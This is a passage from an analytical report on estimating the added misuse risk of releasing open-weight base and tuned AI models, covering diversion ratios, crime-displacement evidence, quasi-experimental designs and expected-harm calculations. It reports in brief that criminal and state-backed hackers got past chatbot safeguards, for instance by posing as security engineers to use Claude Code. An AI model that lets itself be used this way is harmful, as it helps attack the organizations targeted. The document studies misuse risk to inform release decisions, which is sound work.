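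Multiplying r by L also assumes that the monthly harm stays constant, but defenders are likely to reduce it. The size of the effect then depends on what prompts them to act. These invented figures cover the first 12 months. In the second column, an equal model arrives five months late.

| Extra harm from the model | Harm if released now | Harm if an equal model arrives in five months | Added by releasing now |
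|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units every month | 120 | 70 | 50 |
| 10 units in the first month from now, then 1 less each month, whatever the release date | 55 | 15 | 40 |
| 10 units in the first month after release, then 1 less each month | 55 | 49 | 6 |

In the second row, defenders use the time before the release to fix their systems, perhaps with closed models. AISI calls this "preparation time", and an early release takes it away. In the third row, defenders act only once attackers have the model, so delaying the release gains them almost nothing. The later model's remaining 6 units of harm would arrive over the next three months, making the totals equal. A developer who claims that a release adds only a few months of availability therefore has to say what defenders would have done with those months.

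### Testing base weights in the same way

None of these tests used a base model. OpenAI started from a nearly finished version of gpt-oss that had already been through extensive training as an agent. To estimate what base weights add, a developer would have to adapt both versions with the same budget and compare

C(base, b) − C(tuned, b).

With a small budget, the tuned version would probably do better at long hacking tasks. As the budget approaches what the developer spent on post-training, the base version could catch up with or overtake it. The developer should therefore report results for several budgets, because testing a base checkpoint once with a few prompts would cover only the lowest budget.

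The model Kimi K3.1 Pro gives some indication of how much post-training can add. Maier (2026) concludes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot built it on the same base as K3 and gave it much more reinforcement learning. If so, a test of K3 as released would have underestimated what someone could later make from the same base. But Moonshot has far more computing power and expertise than most misusers, so the improvement is closer to the most a state agency could achieve than to what a criminal gang could.

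Maier's conclusion also raises a problem for Moonshot's attempt to limit hacking ability. If K3.1 Pro does share K3's base, removing hacking material from the later training would not have removed what the base had learned. Publishing that base could give a well-funded misuser a starting point without the restriction, though they would still have to supply the missing training.

The timing calculation also depends on whether the developer releases a tuned version with the base model. DeepSeek published both versions of V4 together, so the base version gave people earlier access only to what they could do better with it than with the tuned one. When a developer publishes a base model alone, its effect lasts until an equally useful open model arrives, whether base or tuned.

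## What misusers would have used otherwise

The comparison of capabilities assumed that a misuser picks the best available tool, but people often choose a tool out of habit or because it is free. Estimating the extra misuse from a release therefore requires knowing how many of the new model's users would otherwise have used each alternative, as well as how often people succeed with each tool. Trials can measure success rates, but not what people would otherwise have used, because researchers decide who gets which tool.

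### Counting added successes instead of users

Suppose, using invented figures, that 300 misusers adopt a newly released set of weights to commit fraud and 12 percent of them succeed. Without the release, 210 would have used another open model, 60 would have used a closed service and 30 would have given up.

| What they would have used | People | Success rate without the release | Successes without it | Successes with it | Added |
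|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another open model | 210 | 10% | 21.0 | 25.2 | 4.2 |
| A closed service | 60 | 6% | 3.6 | 7.2 | 3.6 |
| Nothing | 30 | 0% | 0.0 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Total | 300 | | 24.6 | 36.0 | 11.4 |

The release adds 11.4 successful frauds. If an investigator found the model on the computers of all 36 successful fraudsters and blamed the release for every case, they would overstate its effect about threefold.

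Economists call the share of a product's users who would move to a particular alternative, if the product were unavailable, a diversion ratio. Here the ratios are 70 percent to another open model, 20 percent to a closed service and 10 percent to nothing. If N people adopt the model and succeed at rate s, and a share dⱼ of them would otherwise have used alternative j and succeeded at rate sⱼ, then

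added successes = N × (s − Σ dⱼsⱼ) = 300 × (12% − 8.2%) = 11.4.

The people who would have given up are a tenth of the adopters but account for almost a third of the added successes, so the estimate depends heavily on how many of them there are. If 60 people would have given up and only 180 would have used another open model, the release would add 14.4 successes. With the same success rates, it would add 6 if everyone would have used another open model and 36 if everyone would have given up.

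The success rates also have to be those of the people who switched. Suppose researchers measure the 10 percent rate among people still using the older model, after the most capable users have switched to the new one. If those who switched would have succeeded 11 percent of the time with the older model, the release adds only 9.3 successes.

When a developer publishes base and tuned versions together, the likeliest alternative to the base version is the tuned one. Suppose that 30 people adopt the base weights and succeed 12 percent of the time. Without those weights, 28 of them would have altered the tuned version and succeeded 11 percent of the time, and 2 would have used an older open model and succeeded 10 percent of the time. The base weights then add

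3.6 − (3.08 + 0.2) = 0.32 successes,

and counting every success achieved with them would overstate their effect elevenfold. These diversion ratios are guesses, but anyone who can get useful work out of a base model can probably remove a tuned model's refusals too, or find a copy without them. Few such people would have given up.

### Other models and older tools

The best evidence on what low-level criminals turn to comes from their own forums. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) searched a large archive of cybercrime discussions and found almost 98,000 threads mentioning AI from November 2022 to December 2025. They read about 3,200 of these closely and later added a sample running to July 2026.

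Forum users changed tools several times. At first, many wanted "Dark AI", chatbots that sellers advertised as having no restrictions. Interest in these fell after early 2024, and users turned to discussing how to get around the safeguards of mainstream chatbots. From late 2024, they complained that these methods were hard to find and usually stopped working within days. Some switched to open models, which they could run offline and whose safeguards nobody could update. These models were slower and generally less useful. From January 2026, many adopted Claude, mostly for the ordinary programming that an illegal business needs.

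People who said they had developed one Dark AI product wrote that it ran on GPT-J 6B, an open base model from 2021, and that anyone could get results as good or better by tricking ChatGPT. By their account, the product gave customers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. Other forum users also described Dark AI products as not particularly useful. If some buyers would otherwise have used a better chatbot, the product reduced their chance of success. Because people sometimes use a model that is worse than what they already have, releasing one can reduce the number of successful misuses.

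For many novices, the realistic alternative to a new model is an older tool. Hughes and colleagues found that people with little skill got less from AI coding help than from ready-made scripts shared on forums. A new model would add little to what these people can do, even if they had never used a language model.

Misusers have different alternatives for other crimes. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child abuse imagery. Closed services are presumably a poor substitute for this purpose, so a better open image model could add more abuse than the forum evidence on hacking suggests. Analysts therefore need a separate diversion ratio for each kind of misuse.

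People can also combine a new model with other tools to do more than the model could alone. Bengio and colleagues warn that open weights let more people "leverage and augment existing capabilities" for malicious purposes.

### Switching to another kind of attack

The 30 people who would have given up on the fraud might have committed another crime instead. Suppose half would have tried a different, equally harmful scam and succeeded 8 percent of the time. That adds 1.2 successes to the scenario without the release and lowers the release's net effect from 11.4 to 10.2.

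Economists have studied this kind of switching in terrorism. In the University of Alabama's *For Terrorists, It's All About Resources*, the economist Walter Enders explains that terrorist groups have limited money and people, so if one type of attack comes to require more of them, the groups should move to similar types that now require relatively less. Enders and Sandler (1993) tested this in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, using quarterly counts of international attacks from 1968 to 1988. They used a vector autoregression, a set of equations in which the number of attacks of each type depends on the recent numbers of every type. They added terms that take effect when a policy begins, to estimate how much each type of attack rose or fell with the policy.

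American airports began screening passengers with metal detectors on January 5, 1973, and airports elsewhere soon followed. Sandler (2003), in *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism*, gives the estimates from the 1993 study:

| Type of attack | Change per quarter after metal detectors |
|---|---|
| Skyjackings | 14 fewer |
| Hostage-taking that did not involve planes | Almost 12 more |
| Assassinations | 7 more |

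Counting only skyjackings would have made the policy look like a great success. Adding up the three rows would also be misleading, because threats and incidents involving diplomats fell too, and an assassination does a different amount of harm from a hijacking. Attackers made a similar switch after the United States fortified its embassies in October 1976. Attacks on US diplomatic targets fell from about eight a quarter to just over three, but assassinations of diplomats and soldiers outside the protected buildings increased.

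These are before-and-after comparisons, so anything else that changed in early 1973 could account for part of the effect. The total number of attacks varied too much from year to year to reveal the net effect of metal detectors. US government figures that Sandler reproduces show 264 international attacks in 1971, 558 in 1972 and 345 in 1973.

A later review by Lum, Kennedy and Sherley combined five studies of airport security. According to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website, they estimated about 6 fewer hijackings and 7 more attacks of other kinds per period, with no significant change in the total. This is consistent with other attacks completely replacing the hijackings, but also with a moderate net rise or fall in attacks. Four of the five studies used data from 1968 to 1988, so they do not independently confirm one another. According to Public Safety Canada's summary of the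 review, there are almost no high-quality evaluations of counterterrorism.

Unlike metal detectors, which made one type of attack harder, a release makes some types of crime easier. By the same reasoning, criminals should shift toward the crimes the model helps with most, and some of these would replace other crimes. An analyst who counts only the extra phishing would then overstate the extra harm. But a general-purpose model may also save criminals time on everything they do. Sandler argues that policies that take away terrorists' resources should reduce attacks of every kind, so a model that in effect gives criminals more resources could increase several kinds of crime at once. Enders and Sandler found that some types of attack rise and fall together while others replace each other.

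Attackers also change their timing. After the American raid on Libya in 1986, terrorism rose briefly but returned to its old level within months, which Sandler attributes to groups carrying out planned attacks early. If misusers hurry to use a new model before defenders adapt, harm in the first weeks after a release will include some crimes that would otherwise have happened later.

### How often ordinary crime moves elsewhere

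Criminologists have found much less switching. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make a particular crime harder to commit, such as better locks or street lighting. The evaluations allowed about 570 checks for displacement, which means that crime moved instead of stopping. The review found signs of displacement in 26 percent of the checks. In 27 percent it found the opposite, a "diffusion of benefits", in which crime also fell where nobody had taken any measures.

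The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* breaks the results down by type:

| What offenders changed | Checks | Share with signs of displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Their method | 49 | 22% |
| The kind of crime | 140 | 26% |
| The target | 80 | 33% |
| The place | 272 | 23% |
| The time | 31 | 36% |

The percentages show how often evaluators saw signs of displacement, whether it involved a handful of crimes or most of them, so the 26 percent figure is not the share of prevented crimes that happened anyway. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, two reviewers recorded whether the evidence was "consistent with" displacement, which is a loose test. The best evidence on the size of the effect comes from 13 evaluations in which Guerette and Bowers could compare the crime that moved to nearby places with the crime prevented. On average,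 less crime moved than the measures had prevented.

Evaluators may also have missed some displacement. Offenders can move to places with no data or to crimes that are harder to detect, such as internet fraud, the Center's example. Still, tighter identity checks in Sweden greatly reduced check fraud, with no sign that fraudsters had moved to any of a range of other likely crimes.

Motivation probably explains much of the difference between this evidence and the terrorism studies. The Center expects opportunists to give up when a crime becomes harder, and career criminals to look for another way to make money. Organized terrorist groups are even more committed. Without a particular release, casual misusers of AI would therefore be more likely to do nothing, while determined ones would find another tool. A release might lead many people to casual misuse but add little to what a professional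 gang can do.

Little displacement is a concern for a developer because it suggests that people commit some crimes only because they are easy. Making a crime easier could therefore create new offenders. Like the 30 people in the fraud table, they would otherwise have done nothing, so all of their successes count as extra misuse.

The analogy with crime is weakest for switching between models. A burglar who changes neighborhoods has to learn new streets, and one who takes up fraud has to learn new skills, but someone who changes models can often keep the same software and much the same prompts. The crime studies therefore probably understate how many misusers would have used another model, though they are a reasonable guide to how many would have moved to another crime. The studies also measure what happens when an opportunity disappears. Closing an opportunity may prevent fewer crimes than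 opening it caused, because people who have learned a crime may continue after it gets harder, even if they would never have started had it always been hard.

### How to estimate switching

Researchers could directly ask convicted fraudsters or members of illicit forums which tools they use and what they would do without them. Hughes and colleagues recommend interviews with forum members, partly because forum posts have serious gaps. Posts come from people who like to talk, so they leave out invitation-only groups and may leave out anyone who has found a profitable method and wants to keep it secret. They also don't show how many people use each tool. However, people may be wrong in interviews about what they would have done.

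Usage data from before and after a model's release can show whether people switched to it from other models. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) uses three months of daily figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell, with no obvious change for rival companies' models. When Gemini 2.0 Flash came out, use of comparable models did not fall, and Fradkin suggests that Gemini expanded the market. The most popular apps used several models at once, so one model can gain a user without another losing one.

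The method assumes that nothing else important happened at the same time and that the release did not draw people to OpenRouter or away from it. Daily use of OpenRouter as a whole also rose about fivefold in those three months, so a rival whose use stayed level may still have missed out on customers it would otherwise have gained. The users were mostly ordinary programmers and people chatting with fictional characters, and misusers who run weights at home don't appear in such data.

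Bans and police raids reveal switching among people who are breaking the law. If a service with a known share of some illicit activity closes, and nothing else changes, then

share of its activity that moved elsewhere = 1 − (fall in total activity ÷ the service's share of activity).

If a service behind 60 percent of attacks closes and attacks fall by 30 percent, half of its activity has moved.

Police have repeatedly seized websites that charge a few dollars a month to knock victims offline by flooding them with traffic. These seizures are a large test of what misusers do when they lose a tool. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff et al., 2025) examines the seizure of 49 web addresses in December 2022, which closed about half of the sites then operating. More than half of the seized sites came back, typically within a day, but they had 80 to 90 percent fewer visitors at their new addresses.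 Attacks worldwide fell by 20 to 40 percent, for about six weeks at most. When police seized 13 more addresses in May 2023, every site returned and attacks hardly changed.

The drop in visitors suggests that customers don't immediately follow a service to its new address, even when it offers the same thing. The recovery in attacks suggests that most of the activity had resumed on one service or another within two months. A developer who looked only at the first week after a ban would therefore underestimate substitution. Vu and colleagues' figures don't give a reliable diversion ratio, though, because police also set up fake attack sites and bought advertisements warning customers that they were breaking the law. Some people may have stopped because they were afraid, not because they lacked a service.

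Bans on AI models are harder to interpret. In May 2025, the model-sharing site Civitai banned models that imitate real people, after pressure from payment companies. Users then copied more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) had counted over 34,000 such models, mostly on Civitai, so the copies amount to roughly 15 percent. But volunteers probably saved the popular ones first, and the number of surviving files doesn't show how many users followed them to Hugging Face. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that Civitai also cited new laws in the United States and Europe, which may have deterred some users even without the ban.

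An outage at a closed service comes closer to a natural experiment, because it is usually unrelated to misusers' plans. Other companies could check whether suspicious requests to their own models rise while a competitor is down. An outage of a few hours would show only the fastest switching, since most people can wait that long. It would also measure switching away from closed models, whereas people deciding whether to release weights need to know what users of open weights would have used otherwise. Outages can't measure that directly, because downloaded weights keep working when a hosting site fails.

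Prices are useful evidence because illicit sellers advertise them. One seller on the forums offered fake nude images for a dollar each in 2023, and Hughes and colleagues suggest that the price of such services over time could indicate how well safeguards work. If a release makes the images cheaper to produce, prices should fall and sales should rise. If it lets customers make the images themselves, prices and sales may both fall while the total number of images rises. Researchers would have to track the volume of abuse along with the price. If neither changed after the release of a new base model, the people misusing it probably already had something about as good.

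## Evidence from releases that have already happened

Developers have published model weights for years, so researchers can also study how actual harm changed afterward. Because release dates aren't random, researchers have to estimate from other data how much harm would have occurred without a release. Methods for doing this are called quasi-experimental designs.

### Three designs for estimating an effect afterward

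In an interrupted time series, researchers extend the trend from before the release and compare it with what actually happened. They fit

Yₜ = a + bt + cDₜ + d(t − T)Dₜ + error,

where Yₜ is the harm in month t, T is the month of the release, and Dₜ is 0 before the release and 1 from then on. The slope of the old trend is b. Researchers attribute to the release any sudden jump, c, and any change in the slope, d. If fraud reports have been rising by 5 a month and stand at 150 just before a release, the old trend predicts 180 six months later. If there are actually 210, the estimated effect is 30 reports that month, only half of the rise since the release. The estimate is wrong if the old trend would have changed anyway, or if something else happened at about the same time.

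A difference-in-differences comparison adds a control series, which the release should not affect:

effect = (treated after − treated before) − (control after − control before).

Suppose a new base model writes good Danish but poor Finnish, and banks in the two countries count phishing reports each month.

| Language | Before the release | After it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | 200 | 290 | +90 |
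| Finnish | 100 | 120 | +20 |

The estimated effect is 90 − 20 = 70 reports a month. This assumes that without the release, Danish phishing would have grown by the same number of reports as Finnish phishing. If it would instead have grown by the same percentage, it would have reached 240 reports a month, and the effect is 50. Researchers can't tell from the table which assumption is right, so they should choose one beforehand or report both estimates.

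An event study repeats the comparison for every month, measuring each change from the last month before the release.

| Months from the release | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | 194 | 197 | 200 | 230 | 270 | 290 |
| Finnish | 95 | 97 | 100 | 107 | 113 | 120 |
| Estimated effect | −1 | 0 | 0 | 23 | 57 | 70 |

The estimates before the release are close to zero, which makes it more plausible that the two series would have continued to move together without the release. If Danish phishing had already been rising faster, the release would be a poor explanation for the later gap. The estimates after the release show how quickly criminals took up the model.

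### Image generators and sexual imagery

The strongest observational evidence concerns open image generators, which people use to make sexual images of others without their consent. This harm is common, and some of the people responsible share their tools publicly.

*Deepfakes on Demand*, a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, counted 34,439 model variants on Civitai that their uploaders had tagged "Celebrity". Each variant is an open image generator, or more often a small add-on for one, trained to depict a particular person. People downloaded these variants 14.9 million times between Civitai's launch in November 2022 and December 2024. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) found almost the same number using a different method. Of the 221,304 Civitai files it surveyed, 33,804, or about 15 percent, carried a flag for imitating a real person.

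Both figures are counts of tools, not of images or victims, and one variant may produce thousands of abusive images or none. Uploaders had tagged 14.5 percent of the celebrity variants "sexy" and well under 1 percent "nude", but Civitai prohibited sexual images of real people, so uploaders had a reason to avoid such labels. One user was responsible for 975 variants. The count also leaves out variants that people made and kept to themselves.

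Uploads rose sharply in August 2024, the month Black Forest Labs released its open image generator Flux. This is an informal interrupted time series, and the timing is consistent with the release having caused the rise. Flux produced better images than earlier open models and was cheap to adapt. In a more detailed sample from Civitai, 35 percent of Flux variants imitated real people, compared with 11 percent of variants of Stable Diffusion, an older family of open generators.

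The two percentages are not a fair comparison, however, because the Flux variants all date from the last months of the study, when making deepfakes may have been more popular. Stable Diffusion variants from the same months would be a better control. Some uploaders may also have made Flux variants of celebrities they had already targeted with Stable Diffusion variants, which adds to the count of variants without adding a victim. *Deepfakes on Demand* cites a report that sexually explicit deepfakes had already increased by 87 percent from 2022 to 2023, so an estimate that ignored this earlier trend would overstate Flux's effect.

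The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organization that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to remove it, counts illegal images and videos instead of models. This table combines figures from its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* with the half-year count in Pandey's (2026) *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*. Some entries were calculated by subtraction.

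| AI-generated material | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports containing it | 193 | 491 | – |
| Images and videos | About 7,000 | 8,029 | – |
| Videos alone | 13 | 3,443 | – |
| Still images alone | About 7,000 | About 4,500 | 6,310 |

The trend depends on what is counted. From 2024 to 2025, reports rose by 154 percent, but the number of images and videos rose by only about 14 percent. Analysts found 40 percent more still images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, but the 2025 count was low, about a third below that of 2024.

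The foundation suggests that the open video models released in 2025 may have contributed to the jump in videos. Its analysts have the impression that offenders moved from making stills to videos, although they don't record this. If offenders did switch, some of the videos replaced images they would have made anyway. The switch would still matter, because 65 percent of the AI videos fell into the most severe legal category, compared with 33 percent of the AI images.

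A third series consists of reports made by children. In the first half of 2026, British children made 420 reports of sexual images of themselves that they believed somebody had faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. These reports are closer to a count of victims, but they include images made with ordinary editing software.

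None of these figures separates the effect of open weights from that of closed tools. *Deepfakes on Demand* counted only variants of open models, so it offers no comparison with closed ones. The Internet Watch Foundation's totals cover material from any AI tool, and its analysts have found such images on chatbot services and seen "nudifying" apps gain new functions. Sorting the images by app would not solve the problem, because an app that looks closed to its customers may run on weights its operator downloaded. Researchers would need to know which model made each image and track both open and closed models over time.

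Still, the evidence supports the claim that open image generators, as a group, made extra misuse possible. Nobody could have built and shared the Civitai variants if no developer had ever published weights, and closed services usually filter sexual images of real people. The size of the effect on victims is much less certain, because some offenders would have used photo editing or an app instead. The effect of any single release is even less certain, because similar models may already be available, as Stable Diffusion was when Flux came out.

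The comparison with language models is also loose. People often call Flux a "base model" because they build variants on it, but the term means something different for language models.

### Hackers who used open language models

Most of the evidence on language models comes from individual cases. To blame an attack on the release of a model's weights, investigators would have to know that the attackers used the model, depended on its weights being public, and would have done less damage with their other tools. Most reports show only that the attackers used the model.

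Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a Chinese-speaking hacker who set up DeepSeek's model to find and attack computer systems on its own. DeepSeek publishes its weights, but the hacker used the company's hosted service, so he could have done the same if DeepSeek had kept the weights secret.

The attacks that DeepSeek's model ran also failed. The breaches that Unit 42 confirmed, including data theft from three organizations, came from campaigns the hacker ran by hand. Unit 42 found signs that he used OpenAI's closed coding tool Codex while preparing some of his attacks, but no logs survived to confirm this. Unit 42 nevertheless concludes that AI let him greatly increase the speed and scale of his campaigns. That may be true of the searching, which took minutes instead of many hours, but no additional breach is known to have resulted.

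OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its rules, and that it had disabled an account it believed was linked to the campaign. Unit 42 thinks such controls probably led the hacker to choose a more permissive model, but as far as anyone can tell, that choice did not affect the number of his victims.

State-backed groups have used DeepSeek's models too. Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5 found Chinese state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after they began delegating work to AI. TeamT5 could not always identify which model a group had used. This is a before-and-after comparison without a control group, so the rise could also reflect new orders, more staff or better tracking by TeamT5. Groups that were already expanding may also have been the quickest to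 adopt AI.

Attackers in the same investigations also used closed models. According to CybersecAsia, TeamT5 linked several groups to DeepSeek but found that another, known as Slime22, had used Anthropic's Claude Code by posing as security engineers. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), which summarizes a WIRED article, reports that CrowdStrike examined four groups whose targets included health care organizations in Argentina. The groups used mostly versions of Claude, along with some DeepSeek models, and all four had got around the models' safeguards. For attackers like these, a closed model is a realistic alternative, which reduces the harm that researchers can attribute to open weights.

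Some attackers use open-weight and closed models together. Deepwatch describes a campaign by suspected Chinese state hackers against targets in Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan, in which DeepSeek-V4-Pro did the reasoning and Claude Code carried out commands. Withholding one of these tools would have stopped the attacks if the hackers needed both, but would have changed little if either could have done the whole job.

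None of these reports identifies a base model among the attackers' tools. They show that hackers now use open-weight language models in ordinary attacks. They give little reason to think that publishing base weights in addition to tuned ones has caused attacks so far, though they are too incomplete to rule this out.

### Why release dates make poor experiments

Developers now release models too close together for researchers to separate their effects on misuse easily. GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 all came out in the summer of 2026, so their effects overlap if criminals need three months to learn a model, use it and get noticed. The problem is worst when a developer publishes base and tuned weights together, as DeepSeek did with V4, because researchers can't tell from dates alone how much each contributed to a later change in misuse.

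Researchers could avoid this problem by looking at what people built. *Deepfakes on Demand* sorted model variants by whether they came from Flux or Stable Diffusion, and researchers could similarly count how many harmful variants of a language model came from its base version and how many from its tuned version. These counts would show which version people chose, but not what they would have done if only the tuned version had existed. They would also cover only the variants people shared.

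People may also change their behavior before a release they expect, such as that of GLM-5.3. Suppose fraudsters normally commit 100 frauds a month, but postpone 20 from the month before a release to the month after it so they can use the new model. If the model also makes 10 more frauds possible, the count goes from 80 to 130. Comparing the two months would put the effect at 50, five times the true figure. Defenders who prepare before the release cause the opposite error, because they reduce the harm that follows it.

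Released weights reach every country at once, so researchers have to compare people or crimes that the model helps a lot with others that it helps less, as in the Danish and Finnish example. If the model also caused 5 of the additional Finnish phishing reports, subtracting the Finnish increase makes the estimated effect too low by 5. Criminals switching targets causes a larger error in the other direction. If they move 10 attacks from Finnish customers to Danish ones, the Danish count rises by 10 and the Finnish count falls by 10, so the estimated effect is 20 even though the total number of attacks has not changed.

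Changes in detection can look like changes in harm, because

recorded cases = actual cases × share detected.

If the number of cases stays at 1,000 but investigators find 30 percent of them instead of 20 percent, recorded cases rise from 200 to 300. The Internet Watch Foundation acknowledges that its totals depend on where its analysts look and what the public reports. A control series corrects for better detection only if detection improves equally for both series, which is unlikely when a well-known release leads investigators to search for that model in particular.

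Better models can also make AI-generated images harder to detect. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) explains that analysts often recognize an image as synthetic only because they already know the victim in it. A more realistic generator could therefore increase abuse while reducing the number of images that analysts identify as AI-generated.

Private use of open weights is the hardest to measure, because someone who runs a model at home leaves no record with its developer. Investigators could examine the operations that CrowdStrike and Unit 42 describe because the attackers' files were exposed on the internet. In *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, Biasini (2026) analyzed prompts from attackers' computers, but these came from programs such as Claude Code and Codex, which mostly rely on models in the cloud. This sample can't show how many other attackers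 run downloaded weights.

Suppose 100 attacks use open weights and 100 use closed models, and investigators identify the model in 10 of the open-weight attacks and 40 of the closed-model attacks. Open weights would then account for a fifth of the identified cases, even though they were used in half of all the attacks.

### Common harms and rare catastrophes

With enough cases, researchers can overcome some of these difficulties. If a country records 1,000 independent frauds a month, chance typically moves the monthly count up or down by about √1,000 ≈ 32. A 10 percent rise would add 100, which would stand out within a few months. Researchers could then divide the cases by language, type of victim or type of fraud, and look for a larger rise where the model should help most.

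Cases often come in clusters, which makes the counts noisier. The Internet Watch Foundation's 8,029 images and videos in 2025 came from 491 reports, so a few large collections can change the total considerably. There are still enough reports each year to study a trend.

Biological attacks are too rare for this. The terrorism database that Mouton and colleagues cite contains 36 in 50 years, or about 0.7 a year. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling with a 5 percent test, even if they knew the old rate exactly, researchers would need a period in which they expected about ten attacks at that rate. That takes

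10 ÷ 0.72 ≈ 14 years.

Dozens of other models would come out in that time. Attacks that kill thousands are much rarer. If such an attack normally happened once every 50 years, detecting a doubling of that rate would take about 500 years.

A quiet period after a release is therefore very weak evidence of safety. At a rate of one attack in 50 years, the chance of two years without one is

e^(−2/50) ≈ 96%.

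If the release made attacks five times as likely, the chance would still be

e^(−10/50) ≈ 82%.

Researchers could instead count more frequent events that might lead to a catastrophe, such as attempts to obtain dangerous materials that end in arrest. They would then have to estimate how many of those attempts would otherwise have succeeded. Even after an attack, investigators would have only one case, and they would still have to work out whether the attackers could have carried it out without the model.

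## From measured uplift to expected harm and a release decision

Since researchers can't count attacks that almost never happen, a developer has to estimate catastrophic harm from its parts. Trials provide evidence on only one of those parts.

### The parts of expected harm

Divide the people who might misuse a model into types, such as lone amateurs, criminal gangs and state agencies. Then

expected harm = Σᵢ Nᵢ × aᵢ × sᵢ × hᵢ,

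where Nᵢ is the number of actors of type i, aᵢ is the chance that one of them attempts an attack in a given year, sᵢ is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and hᵢ is the average harm from a success. The marginal risk of a release is this sum with the release minus the same sum without it.

A randomized trial estimates how a model changes s, for one type of person and usually on a harmless substitute task. It doesn't estimate N, a or h, because the researchers recruit the participants, tell them what to attempt and stop before anyone does harm. The researchers also decide how long participants keep trying. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) instead models the chance of success as depending on how much time a misuser chooses to spend.

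Experts also disagree most about the missing terms. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, asked nine security specialists how AI would change one kind of attack. Their estimates varied much more for the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than for the chance of success. Some of this is expected because a probability can't exceed 1. But across nine models of different attacks, all four terms contributed to the added risk. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) likewise expresses more confidence that terrorists' success rate will rise than that attempts or severity will, and notes that the increases would compound.

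### An illustrative calculation

Suppose people make 100 attempts a year at some biological attack, each with a 0.1 percent chance of success. Both figures are invented. They give 0.1 expected successes a year, or one every ten years. Now suppose a model multiplies the chance of success by 1.42, the pooled estimate from Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, which has an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The second row of the table also assumes that the release raises the number of attempts by half, which is another invented figure.

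| Expected successes a year | Ratio of 0.74 | Ratio of 1.42 | Ratio of 2.62 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 attempts | 0.074 | 0.142 | 0.262 |
| 150 attempts | 0.111 | 0.213 | 0.393 |

In the central case, the release adds 0.113 expected successes a year, and well over half of that comes from the assumed increase in attempts. In the first column, the model makes people worse at the task, but expected successes still rise from 0.100 to 0.111 because more people try.

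The 50 additional attempts may come from less capable people. If those attempts have half the usual chance of success, the central figure falls from 0.213 to about 0.178. The interval reflects only the uncertainty in the ratio, not in the chance of success without the model. If that chance is actually 0.01 percent or 1 percent, every figure in the table is wrong by a factor of ten.

Most importantly for a base release, the ratio of 1.42 is measured against the web alone, and people who already have capable open models would probably gain much less. If the ratio were 1.05 and there were no extra attempts, the release would add 0.005 successes a year.

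### Whether a laboratory ratio applies to a whole attack

An attack has several stages, and its chance of success is the product

s = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ,

where each p is the chance of completing a stage after completing the earlier ones. If a model multiplies one of these by 1.42 and leaves the rest alone, it multiplies s by 1.42 too. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, argue that help with the informational stages of a biological attack may matter little while the physical stages remain very hard. This is true of the absolute gain, which stays small, but a hard stage does not by itself reduce the ratio.

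Other factors do change the ratio. A model that multiplied the chance of completing each of three stages by 1.42 would multiply s by 1.42³ ≈ 2.9. If people already complete a stage 80 percent of the time, no model can multiply their chance of completing it by more than 1.25. People who complete the laboratory work only because a model helped them may also be worse than average at the stages that follow, which would bring the overall ratio below 1.42.

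Some stages also have alternative routes. Suppose that an attacker can complete a stage in two independent ways, with chances of 10 and 30 percent. His chance of completing it by at least one of them is

1 − (0.9 × 0.7) = 37%.

If a model multiplies the smaller chance by 1.42, the total rises only to about 40 percent, a ratio of 1.08.

For hacking, researchers can multiply the estimated success rates of an attack's stages and compare the result with a test of the whole attack. Anterola and colleagues multiplied estimates for the stages of breaking into a company's network and got an 8.4 percent chance of success. In AISI's simulation of such an attack, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts. These two estimates of the chance of success differ sevenfold. The stage estimates came from a different kind of attack, and the simulation had no defenders, so neither is a reliable guide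 to real companies. In biology, nobody has a success rate for whole attacks to compare with the stage estimates. The ratio of 1.42 is therefore only a placeholder, and a developer should try a wide range of values.

### Many novices and a few experts

A tiny gain for many people can add as much harm as a large gain for a few. These figures are invented.

| Who attempts the attack | Attempts a year | Chance without the release | Chance with it | Added successes |
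|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.1 |
| Experts | 10 | 10% | 11% | 0.1 |

The risk ratio is 2 for the novices and only 1.1 for the experts, but the release adds the same number of successes in each group. Detecting these gains would take about 235,000 novices or 15,000 experts per arm, more than any realistic trial could enroll. If an expert's successful attack did ten times as much harm as a novice's, the experts would account for ten-elevenths of the added harm.

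The experts' row probably matters more for base weights, because few novices could use them. Murray and colleagues found no general pattern in whether AI helped low-level or high-level attackers more, so a developer can't safely assume that one group's results apply to the other.

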